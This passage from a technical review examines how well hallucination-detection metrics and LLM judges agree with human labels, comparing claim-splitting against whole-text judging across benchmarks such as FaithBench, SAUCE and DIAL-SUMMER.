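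*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports that models detect wrong entities more easily than wrong relations or hallucinations that affect a whole sentence, especially in summaries of dialogue. This finding is about how hard the errors are to detect, not how often they occur. Nuanced errors plausibly now make up a large share of the total, but none of these studies measures that share.

### Whether people count them as errors

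Experts often don't mention particular kinds of hallucination unless asked about them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), only one to three of ten experts named specific types of hallucination when they reviewed answers without guidance. More experts found problems such as invented citation details when they had a list of possible errors. They can presumably overlook a missing qualifier too.

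In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined whether annotators forgive small errors in mostly accurate texts. Benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts using both the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and the mean, which is the share of sentences that pass. A summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

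On two of the four benchmarks, the mean correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models. On the other two, the mean correlated better for three of the five. The minimum should correlate better if annotators follow the strict rule and the models make few enough mistakes.

The two benchmarks with the clearest results have weaknesses. HaluEval contains hallucinated texts that ChatGPT was prompted to produce, so its labels are a poor guide to how annotators judge. In the other benchmark, more than half of the sentences the researchers checked by hand were fragments or too unclear to label.

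A second experiment, more relevant to fact-based metrics, used two datasets in which people had labelled each summary sentence as a whole. A language model split the sentences into about five atomic facts each, using FActScore's prompt, and the same five models checked every fact. All five models rejected at least one fact in 13.9 per cent of the sentences that people had passed in one dataset, and in 9.8 per cent in the other. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from the first and five from the second. This suggests that roughly one in twenty of the sentences people had passed contained an error, though samples of ten are too small for a reliable estimate.

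Several of the confirmed errors were nuanced:

- **A proposal became a fact.** A sentence stated that a city would provide land for housing, but the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms.
- **A condition disappeared.** A sentence gave certain concentrations as generally valid, although the source limited them to two laboratory systems.
- **A majority became unanimous.** A sentence described a vote as unanimous, but the source showed only that the resolution had passed.

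In these cases, splitting the sentence and checking its facts exposed an error that the annotators had missed. A metric that correctly flags such a sentence correlates less well with the human labels, so low correlation alone does not show that a metric misses nuanced errors. But the review covered only sentences that the annotators had passed and the models had rejected, so it could not reveal errors that only the annotators had caught.

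### The Mirage of Hallucination Detection

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, subtitled *The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, found that most metrics did not agree consistently with human labels. The study covers four datasets of conversations and questions, 37 language models and six sets of metrics:

- **Word overlap:** ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU and Knowledge F1
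- **Word vectors:** BERTScore, and K-BERTScore, which compares the output with the source
- **Trained evaluators:** two scores from a system called UniEval, for consistency and for groundedness in the source
- **Question answering:** Q²
- **Classifiers and judges:** Critic, an entailment classifier trained on conversations, and a language-model judge
- **A combination** of five of these scores

Of the metrics the study tested, only the word-overlap metrics are fact-based, and only if n-grams count as facts. The study did not test any metric that splits an output into triples or short claims.

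The next table gives the results on five sets of labelled responses. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. Kulkarni and colleagues say random guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures, but weighted F1 and PRAUC scores are not directly comparable.

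| Metric | Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Weighted F1 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Language-model judge | Weighted F1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| UniEval consistency | PRAUC | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| K-BERTScore | PRAUC | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Q² | PRAUC | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Combination | PRAUC | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The study leaves all the word-overlap metrics out of its comparison with human labels, so it has no figure for how well any fact-based metric agrees with people. It does show that classifiers, similarity scores and question-answering metrics are unreliable across datasets.

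The results are also weak evidence of how well the metrics agree with people on recent output. The 37 models wrote responses for two of the datasets, but those responses have no human labels, so the agreement figures come from the other two, BEGIN and HaluEval. BEGIN contains responses by older models such as GPT-2 and T5, and HaluEval contains hallucinations written by ChatGPT. The study calls its judge GPT-4, but it used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

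The "mirage" in the subtitle refers partly to metrics that look accurate because nearly all the responses in a dataset have the same label. On one part of BEGIN, UniEval's consistency score marked 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated but still had a weighted F1 of 0.75, not far below the judge's 0.84.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with one another. This is less surprising than it sounds. If the errors of two metrics are unrelated:

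> correlation between the metrics = correlation of the first with the truth × correlation of the second with the truth

Two metrics that each correlate at 0.5 with the truth would correlate at 0.25 with each other, so weak correlations are normal among mediocre metrics. They also don't show which errors the metrics miss. A negative correlation is more serious, because two useful metrics should not move in opposite directions. UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge on BEGIN.

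### FaithBench and its difficult cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has more recent outputs and includes metrics that split them into claims. It collected 750 summaries by having ten models each summarize the same 75 short passages. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier, so even these results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

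Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked unfaithful passages in the summaries. At least two people labelled each summary, and they assigned every marked passage to one of three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not harmless | Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. |
| Benign | A hallucination that readers would accept, because common sense or general knowledge supports it | Figures on where a university's students come from | The university has a diverse student body. |
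| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. |

The annotators' guide also gives "The Earth was flat" as an unwanted version of "The Earth was believed flat", so people can count a widened scope or a dropped attribution as an error when instructed to. After the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for separating faithful summaries from unwanted hallucinations, and 0.58 with questionable cases as a third class. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

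The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of selected methods on whole summaries and single sentences. Questionable passages count as hallucinations, and benign ones do not.

| Method | How it works | Whole summaries | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, with GPT-4o | Splits the summary into claims | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| TruLens, with GPT-4o | Splits the summary into sentences or claims | 61.1 | 50.1 |
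| o1-mini | Judges the text directly | 61.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judges the text directly | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| HHEM-2.1 | Classifier | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| MiniCheck-DeBERTa | Classifier | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| AlignScore-large | Classifier | 52.0 | 56.0 |

A fact-based metric had the best result, 62 per cent. In the preprint, Bao and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 660 summaries. None of those detectors split the summaries into smaller parts, and the best balanced accuracy was 58 per cent. FaithBench is therefore evidence that detectors of all kinds did badly on these summaries, but not that fact-based metrics did worse than the others.

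The sentence-level results are less favourable to splitting. Ragas and TruLens fell to chance. The language-model judges also did worse on single sentences, but by less, while most of the classifiers improved. Bao and colleagues suggest that Ragas and TruLens judge summaries well overall but overlook individual statements. The test counts any sentence a system did not check as passed, so omissions during extraction count against the system. A system may also flag a faulty summary because of the wrong sentence, which counts as one success at the summary level and two mistakes at the sentence level.

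#### The effect of choosing disputed summaries

Bao and colleagues ran five detectors, three classifiers and two GPT models acting as judges, and kept only passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages that were unclear or needed specialist knowledge.

This choice lowers the scores of the five detectors, however good they are. When the detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries must lie between 40 and 60 per cent.

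Suppose that five detectors are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or 5.1 per cent. On the summaries where they split three to two, their average accuracy is:

> (0.205 × 3/5 + 0.051 × 2/5) ÷ (0.205 + 0.051) = 56 per cent

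Detectors that are 80 per cent accurate on ordinary summaries could score 56 per cent on a benchmark of disputed ones. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for difficult cases.

The selection may also distort comparisons between methods. GPT-4o as a judge was one of the five detectors and Ragas was not, so some of Ragas's lead of six percentage points could come from how the summaries were chosen. But AlignScore was not one of the five either and scored only 52 per cent, so being left out did not guarantee a good score.

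A program can do better than 62 per cent on this benchmark, since *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a language-model judge with a different prompt. FaithBench doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from nuanced errors. The annotators explained most of their marks, but the evaluation of the detectors did not use the explanations or break down the results by kind of error.

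### Sentences and single facts

An older study seems to show that splitting a text makes it harder to check. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, used the model BLOOMZ-mt to write biographies in 19 languages. For some of the English and Chinese biographies, a native speaker of each language compared the text with Wikipedia and counted the supported facts. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the share of facts that Wikipedia supported.

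| Metric | All sentences | Sentences with a single fact |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Precision of names | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.49 | 0.35 |

ROUGE and the comparison of names, which are both fact-based, did poorly. The entailment classifier compares whole sentences, so it is not fact-based. Kang and colleagues conclude that it works on sentences but struggles with atomic facts, and cite earlier work in which such classifiers failed on simple sentences.

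But the two columns describe different sentences. For the second column, the annotators selected sentences that contained only one simple fact, rather than splitting the same sentences into facts and checking them again. The human scores also have different ranges, because the share of supported facts can only be 0 or 1 when a sentence has a single fact. For example, one longer sentence claims that the footballer Alessandro Del Piero was born on 28 September 1976 in Brescia, and that he is a former Italian professional who played as a forward. The annotator counted four facts. The date was wrong and the birthplace was missing from Wikipedia, so the share was 1/2.

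A longer sentence can also give the classifier more chances to detect an error. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each false fact, it would catch half of the sentences with one false fact and 88 per cent (1 − 0.5³) of those with three. The drop from 0.49 to 0.35 may therefore have little to do with splitting. The classifier is also much weaker than the language models that now verify short claims.

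### High correlations on biographies

The best evidence against the claim of poor agreement comes from biographies, where TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker all had correlations near 0.9 with human scores. But the human score that Liu and colleagues use is itself a share of supported facts, and Lage and Ostermann say the annotators "mirrored" FActScore's procedure by hand. The comparison is therefore circular as a test of fact counting. It shows that a program can reproduce a human count of supported facts, but not that the count reflects how faithful the whole text is.

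A simple model shows how much such a test could hide. Suppose that a reader's overall judgement of a text is:

> overall judgement = share of supported facts − penalty for nuanced errors

Suppose also that the share and the penalty are unrelated and vary equally from text to text. The share then correlates at 1/√2, or 0.71, with the overall judgement. If a metric correlates at 0.9 with the share, and its mistakes are unrelated to nuanced errors, it would correlate at 0.9 × 0.71, or 0.64, with the overall judgement. If the penalty varied twice as much as the share, that correlation would be only 0.40. The published figure, which is the metric's correlation with the share, would be 0.9 in both cases.

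The choice of subjects probably raises the correlations too. In the original FActScore study, ChatGPT wrote far more accurately about well-known people than about obscure ones, so a metric could correlate well with the human scores just by giving lower scores to biographies of obscure people.

The same circularity affects newer tests. Few resources existed for testing fact-checking systems on single sentences, so Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,020 sentences for ElementCheck. They labeled each sentence by matching it to claims from it that people had already checked separately. A sentence that misleads only because of the surrounding text would still count as supported.

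*VetScore* (2026) presents a metric that scores long answers to veterinary questions on both the accuracy of their claims and the harm those claims could do. With the best models, its scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with experts' scores, while a baseline that scored the answers in one step had a lower correlation. But the experts' combined score has the same two parts as the metric's, which gives the metric an advantage over a method that works differently.

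Even a human count of facts is an imperfect standard. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on 73 per cent of them. GPT-5 nano agreed with each student slightly more often, on 76.5 and 77 per cent. FActScore's assumption that such verdicts are beyond debate doesn't seem fully true even for biographies.

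### Comparisons with overall human judgements

A fairer test would compare fact counts with the judgements of people who rate a text as a whole. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) did this for summaries of telephone conversations. Its metric is strictly fact-based: GPT-4o extracts atomic facts from a summary, and an entailment classifier compares each one with short stretches of the conversation. The faithfulness score is the share of these facts that the conversation supports. A separate coverage score measures how many of the conversation's most important facts the summary contains.

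Twelve people ranked summaries from four models by accuracy and by informativeness, producing 132 ranked pairs. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It equals the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Human ranking | SAUCE faithfulness | SAUCE coverage | SummaC classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
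| Informativeness | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Sung and colleagues conclude that their metrics align with human judgement. That conclusion is reasonable for coverage, but for faithfulness the tau of 0.26 is low and barely higher than the classifier's 0.23. With 132 pairs, tau can shift by nearly 0.1 by chance.

People did not agree much with one another either. Two participants put only 60 per cent of pairs in the same order. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.26 means the metric and the human ranking agreed on about 63 per cent. The metric may therefore have been close to the highest agreement possible with such inconsistent rankings, so its low correlation is weak evidence against it.

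The verifier is another likely cause of the low correlation. Sung and colleagues tested it on human-labelled statements about conversations. With the threshold they chose and the whole conversation as the source, it accepted 92 per cent of the supported statements but rejected only 40 per cent of the unsupported ones. Many of its mistakes involved tenses or the identity of the speakers. In one case, speaker A mentioned that another man "plays on MURPHY BROWN", a television series, and the verifier accepted the claim that A plays on it. The error is explicit in the claim, so splitting the text did not cause this mistake.

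Zhang and colleagues' experiment with atomic facts is a larger comparison. People had labelled each sentence as a whole, so their judgements were independent of the fact-based score, which is the share of a sentence's facts that a model accepts. Depending on the model, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, and from 0.06 to 0.28 on MSumBench, another set of summaries. These correlations are far below the 0.9 for biographies.

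Nuanced errors explain only part of this gap. Random mistakes about single facts partly cancel out over the dozens of facts in a biography, but less so over the about five facts in each of these sentences. The verifiers were also fairly small open models. On MSumBench, the correlation was 0.06 with OLMo-3-7B and 0.28 with Qwen3-32B, although both checked the same facts. Some of the human labels were also wrong, as the overlooked conditions and overstatements show.

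The correlations were even lower when a sentence counted as faithful only if all its facts passed: 0.17 to 0.34 on TofuEval and 0.03 to 0.20 on MSumBench. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that annotators forgive small errors. But this rule also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects one supported fact in ten, a faithful sentence with five facts has a 41 per cent chance of failing. Neither this experiment nor SAUCE's compared agreement on texts with and without nuanced errors, so neither shows how much of the disagreement those errors cause.

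## Whether judging the whole text works better

The main alternative to counting facts is to give a language model the source and the complete output and ask for one verdict. The model processes all the sentences together and in order, so it can in principle detect changes in meaning that checking each fact separately would miss. How often it does depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of error.

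### What the judge reads and returns

In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) uses a short prompt that gives a model a question, a reference answer and the answer to judge. Zhang instructs the model to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, to ignore style, and not to break the answer into claims. The model returns a verdict (supported, partially supported or unsupported), a score from 1 to 5, a list of unsupported or missing points, and a short reason.

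*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers written from long documents, uses a stricter rule under which a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The developers tried seven prompts on 402 human-labelled responses and kept the best one for each judge model. The final score combines several judges' verdicts. For the benchmark's second version, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared judge models and prompts again on 320 labelled responses.

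A judge that reads the whole text can compare the order of events in the reversed asthma summary with the order in the source. It can also detect that a summary opens with the price rise while the source opens with the trial. Its advantage is smaller for a widened scope or a dropped hedge. A verifier that checks one claim at a time can also compare "people with asthma" with "adults with mild asthma", provided the extractor has copied the words correctly.

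A judge that reads the whole text also has to be told that a misleading order or omission counts as an error. Under the FACTS rule, the reversed summary should pass because the source supports both of its claims. Even with the right instructions, a judge may miss these errors. On MontageLie's reordered stories, GPT-4o-mini did better when judging whole summaries than when judging separate facts, but it still made many mistakes.

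### The case for splitting

A checker working through a list of claims has to look at each one, but can judge a whole text on a general impression. There is evidence that people do this. In a study of how annotators forgive small errors, Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had passed as a whole but in which all five of the study's models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2 and 40 per cent of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark. A manual review of up to 25 such summaries per benchmark confirmed an error in 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. The result shows only that a text can pass as a whole despite local errors, because it concerns human readers and a single model would raise more false alarms than five in agreement.

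Splitting a response into claims also shows where an error is. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), finds the passage that best supports each claim and the passage that most contradicts it. It flags the whole response if it finds one confident contradiction, however many other claims are correct. A reader can then look up the passage and decide whether the system was right. A whole-text judge can list faults too, but its list doesn't show which other statements it checked.

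An error is easier to correct when its location is known. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against clinical guidelines and rewrites the claims that fail. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After correction, 32 answers (1.7 per cent) still had a genuine error.

In the same system, however, only 45 to 51 per cent of the claims that the verifier rejected were real hallucinations. The verifier had to judge a single sentence using five short passages, and one difficulty was telling real contradictions from those the splitting had created. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a rewrite, but a faithfulness score based on these verdicts would be far too low.

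### Simpler claims and added mistakes

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe the choice as a trade-off. Short claims are easier to verify than long texts, but splitting introduces mistakes of its own, and each extra claim needs its own search for evidence. If A is the verifier's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, then:

> accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − search error)
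>
> accuracy with splitting = A(short claims) × (1 − splitting error) × (1 − accumulated search error)

When the source is a short article, no search is needed, so the only remaining added error comes from splitting the text into claims. Suppose that error is 8 per cent. If a weak verifier is 60 per cent accurate on whole texts and 80 per cent accurate on short claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 60 to 74 per cent (0.80 × 0.92). If a strong verifier is 85 per cent accurate on whole texts and 90 per cent accurate on short claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 85 to 83 per cent.

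The formula is a rough guide. Hu, Long and Wang did not measure the two kinds of error, so it only explains their results after the fact. It also leaves out how mistakes about single claims can accumulate when the verdict on the text depends on every claim.

Their experiments checked claims from Wikipedia and answers by ChatGPT against evidence from searches, so they measured factuality. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

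| Texts | Verifier | Not split | Split by VeriScore's method | Split by FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. MiniCheck's losses on the Wikipedia claims fit this, and so does GPT-4o-mini's loss with FActScore's method. But with VeriScore's claims, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than with whole answers, and AlignScore, the weakest verifier, did worse. With only 184 ChatGPT answers, differences of two points there could be due to chance.

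How a text is split seems to matter more than whether it is split. FActScore's method tended to break simple statements into redundant or ambiguous pieces, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When a language model revised FActScore's claims to fix such faults, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 per cent, just above its result for unsplit answers, so most of the original loss came from bad splitting.

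The evidence that long texts benefit more from splitting is weaker than it looks. Hu, Long and Wang lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them. MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0 to 55.5 per cent, and splitting then raised it by at most one point. But they kept the original labels, even though the added sentences could contain unsupported statements. In a more useful test, GPT-4o had to produce a fixed number of claims from texts of one to nine sentences, and the best scores never required more claims than the text had sentences.

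Training can also improve how a text is split into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* rewarded a small model for writing claims that satisfied a quality checklist and led the verifier to the right verdict. The trained model produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's method. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels and six tests, was 71.8 per cent, compared with 65.5 for FActScore's method and 69.8 for VeriScore's.

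### A comparison with matched prompts

Many comparisons change several things at once. The splitting method may have a longer prompt, more calls to the model or a different verifier. Zhang kept the model, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions the same and compared four ways of judging an answer in a single call:

- **Splitting the answer:** list its claims and check each against the reference.
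- **Judging the whole:** apply the rubric without splitting anything.
- **Splitting the reference:** list its claims and check whether the answer covers each.
- **Splitting both.**

Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two answers apiece. One answer was an exact copy of the reference, and nearly all of these copies passed under every method. The other had a built-in fault. In TruthfulQA, the faulty answer was usually a common misconception. In ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, it covered only half of the readings, and in QAMPARI it gave half of a list. The table shows the percentage of faulty answers that received the right label from the strongest and the smallest of the three judges that used all four methods.

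| Fault | Judge | Splitting the answer | Judging the whole | Splitting the reference | Splitting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Misconception | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Half of the readings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Half of the readings | Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
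| Half of a list | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Half of a list | Gemini Flash Lite | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

A list of an answer's claims cannot include what the answer leaves out, which probably explains the poor results in the third and fourth rows. The whole-text prompt had the advantage of mentioning completeness, which the main splitting prompt did not. But when Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 still labelled only 78 per cent of 50 sampled ASQA answers correctly, compared with 88 to 94 per cent using three versions of the whole-text prompt.

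Most of these omissions would not count as hallucinations. One reference answer says that construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started in July 1923 and work on the arch in October 1928. The faulty answer gives only the first date. Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ones as correct. With these labels, all three judges got one or two more answers right by splitting the answer than by judging it whole. Splitting the reference gave the worst results.

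The misconceptions are a better test of faithfulness, since those answers conflict with the reference. Splitting the answer worked significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the difference for the other two judges could be chance. Some of the advantage may come from the grading. For example, one answer to the question of which side of the road one has to drive on was "the right side", which widens the scope of the reference answer, that it depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled this answer unsupported when splitting it and partially supported when judging it as a whole. Both labels indicate a problem, but only the first counted as correct.

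In every version, the judge had the full answer in its prompt and gave its own overall verdict, so the experiment did not test pipelines that verify each fact in isolation. It also included no faults designed as a reversed order or a dropped hedge. The results support choosing what to split based on what the score should measure, but they don't establish which method is better at finding nuanced errors.

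### Harmless edits and empty sentences

A good metric should change its score when someone corrects an error, but not when someone merely rewords a sentence. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this on six metrics, all of which had done worse on their hard examples, where surface features such as word overlap are misleading. One was a whole-text judge, GPT-4o-mini prompted to score the summary's consistency with its source. The others were a question-answering metric (QuestEval), an entailment metric (SummaC) and three specialised models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). None of the six extracts short claims as FActScore does, so the study doesn't compare the judge with metrics of that kind.

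The test used unfaithful summaries, a person's minimal correction of each, and harmless GPT-4 rewrites of the summaries, such as paraphrases and simplifications. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after these edits than after the corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores to rewrites that expressed the same meaning with a "not". Only the judge consistently rated the corrected summaries higher, and its ratings stayed fairly stable under rewording.

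Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary often raised a metric's score as much as correcting the error did. QuestEval and the judge were the exceptions. A fact-based metric has the same weakness because it measures the share of facts that are supported. If a summary has four supported facts out of five, its factual precision is 0.80. Adding five more facts copied from the source raises it to 0.90, even though the error remains.

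Adding sentences without content can also raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace searched high-scoring summaries for typical phrases and found "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, raised the scores of SummaC and the three specialised models by about 0.10 to 0.15, but barely changed the judge's scores. These gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. In one example, which they chose because it was striking, the AlignScore of a statement about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

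This makes the prompted judge the most robust of the six. Kulkarni and colleagues' "mirage" study is consistent with this, since its GPT-4o-mini judge outscored the only classifier measured on the same scale.

### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

Whole-text judges, like some claim verifiers, can rely on their own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this with Wikipedia articles edited to replace a fact with a false one. For each edited article, GPT-4o-mini scored a false summary that the article supported and a true summary that the article did not support. It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in about 3 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.2 per cent for unedited articles.

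The three per cent figure is small, but it counts only complete reversals. The average gap between supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed when the articles were false, so a judge that has to pass or fail a single summary could be wrong more than three per cent of the time. Such mistakes seem most likely when the source is fiction, covers recent events or corrects an old belief.

In later work on question answering, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with their own knowledge. It didn't test summaries. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o and suggests that it may grow in more capable models. The paper bases this on how GPT-5.2 answered questions when given information that conflicted with its knowledge, not on how it judged other models' answers.

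Results with judges from 2026 are more reassuring. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn small sets of relation triples into sentences. Some triples were true, some had names or dates swapped for others, and some described invented people and places. One set gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, but a model wrote the correct year, 1620, so its sentence was true but unfaithful to the input.

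The researchers rated the faithfulness of 648 texts from 1 to 5 and compared five judge settings with their ratings, using a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On 108 texts that they had not used to tune the prompt, the kappa was 0.76 for Claude Opus 5, about 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. DeepSeek had reached 0.56 on the texts used for tuning, so testing a judge on those texts can overstate how well it agrees with the researchers.

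Kimi K3's scores still exceeded the human ratings by more when the triples were true (0.35 points) than when facts had been swapped (0.16 points). The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. On the same texts, the measured loss of faithfulness caused by swapped facts was 0.05 points with Kimi K3 and 0.18 with DeepSeek. If Kochelka and colleagues had used only DeepSeek, they would have reported a clear effect that was largely due to the judge.

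These are the strongest agreement figures for recent judges, but the texts are easy to check. Each expresses one to nine triples, which leaves little room for misleading emphasis or a dropped condition.

### Which errors judges find in summaries of conversations

The meaning of a conversation depends on who spoke, in what order, and whether a statement was a fact or only something a speaker said. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark ten types of error in 192 Llama-written summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70 per cent of the summaries.

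For each type of error, the judges received a definition and examples, then decided which sentences of the summary contained that error. For missed turns, they checked each turn of the conversation instead. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries, as a percentage.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | 78 | 73 |
| A turn left out | 83 | 60 |
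| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 71 | 73 |
| A speaker's statement presented as fact | 78 | 57 |
| Details linked to the wrong things | 69 | 54 |
| Changed meaning | 55 | 52 |
| Invented conversation | 63 | 65 |
| Added explanation | 73 | 73 |

Most hallucination types occurred in only 15 to 30 per cent of the summaries, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gaps of about 20 points between the two models on missed turns and on statements presented as fact are too large to dismiss.

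Both judges were fairly good at detecting errors in the order of events, which is lost when a text is split into separate facts. In a typical case, the summary gave all of a person's requirements and then said the assistant asked about them, although in the conversation the assistant had asked before the person answered.

Both performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning, which includes exaggeration, questions turned into statements and misread idioms. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes that their annotators rejected under a fairly strict standard. Presenting a speaker's statement as fact resembles dropping a hedge, and some users would accept it in a casual summary. GPT-5 could usually detect it when asked, so a model that can read the whole text also needs an instruction to look for that kind of error.

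Listing error types in the prompt helped the judges only slightly when they had to detect hallucinations in general. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66 to 67 per cent and Claude's from 65 to 68. Ramnath and colleagues did not run a fact-based metric on the same summaries, so the judges cannot be compared directly with one on any of these error types.

### Too many marks and too few

Judges can also differ in how readily they detect errors. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, word overlap performed almost as well as the best entailment model. It beat the other trained measures, including BERTScore (a correlation of 0.57) and an older entailment model (0.08). The language models had a different task, marking each faulty passage, so the study does not show that word overlap beats a whole-text judge.

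For hotels with shorter descriptions, GPT-4o marked 298 passages as errors, while two groups of people marked 144 and 161. Gemma 3 marked 93. o3-mini marked few passages, and did so accurately, but it missed most of the other errors. Asking the models to be more lenient and giving them an example of a correct text made them mark more errors instead of fewer.

The human marks are unreliable and so a poor standard here, and only 24 per cent of the crowd workers passed the attention checks. But the difference between GPT-4o and Gemma 3 as judges doesn't depend on those marks. On the same texts, one would count about three times as many hallucinations as the other.

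### Choosing and combining the methods

Splitting a text into claims is the better default when someone has to find and correct invented names, wrong numbers and other explicit errors, because it shows which claim failed. It is most useful for long outputs, where one false statement is easy to overlook. For a short text and a strong model, a whole-text verdict is often at least as accurate and takes less compute. Checking each sentence is a possible compromise. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) used sentences rather than atomic facts for one step of its evaluation because splitting further took much more compute.

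Catching reversed events requires a judge that sees the whole text. Either method can catch dropped hedges and widened scope, depending mainly on how strict the verifier is and what the prompt tells it to look for. For finding omissions, a list of the source's facts works better than a list of the output's. Someone still has to decide which missing facts would mislead a reader, and there is no comparable test for errors of emphasis.

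Using both methods does not always combine their strengths. In Zhang's experiment, splitting both texts found fewer incomplete ASQA answers than splitting the reference alone, and it used over 70 per cent more tokens than judging the whole text. *CLATTER* (2025) had more success by guiding a reasoning model through a series of steps. The model splits a statement into parts, finds the relevant source passage for each, decides whether that passage supports it, and then gives a verdict on the full statement. This guidance improved both the verdicts and the reasoning behind them. However, the model still judges entailment, so a summary that misleads only through order or omission could pass every step.

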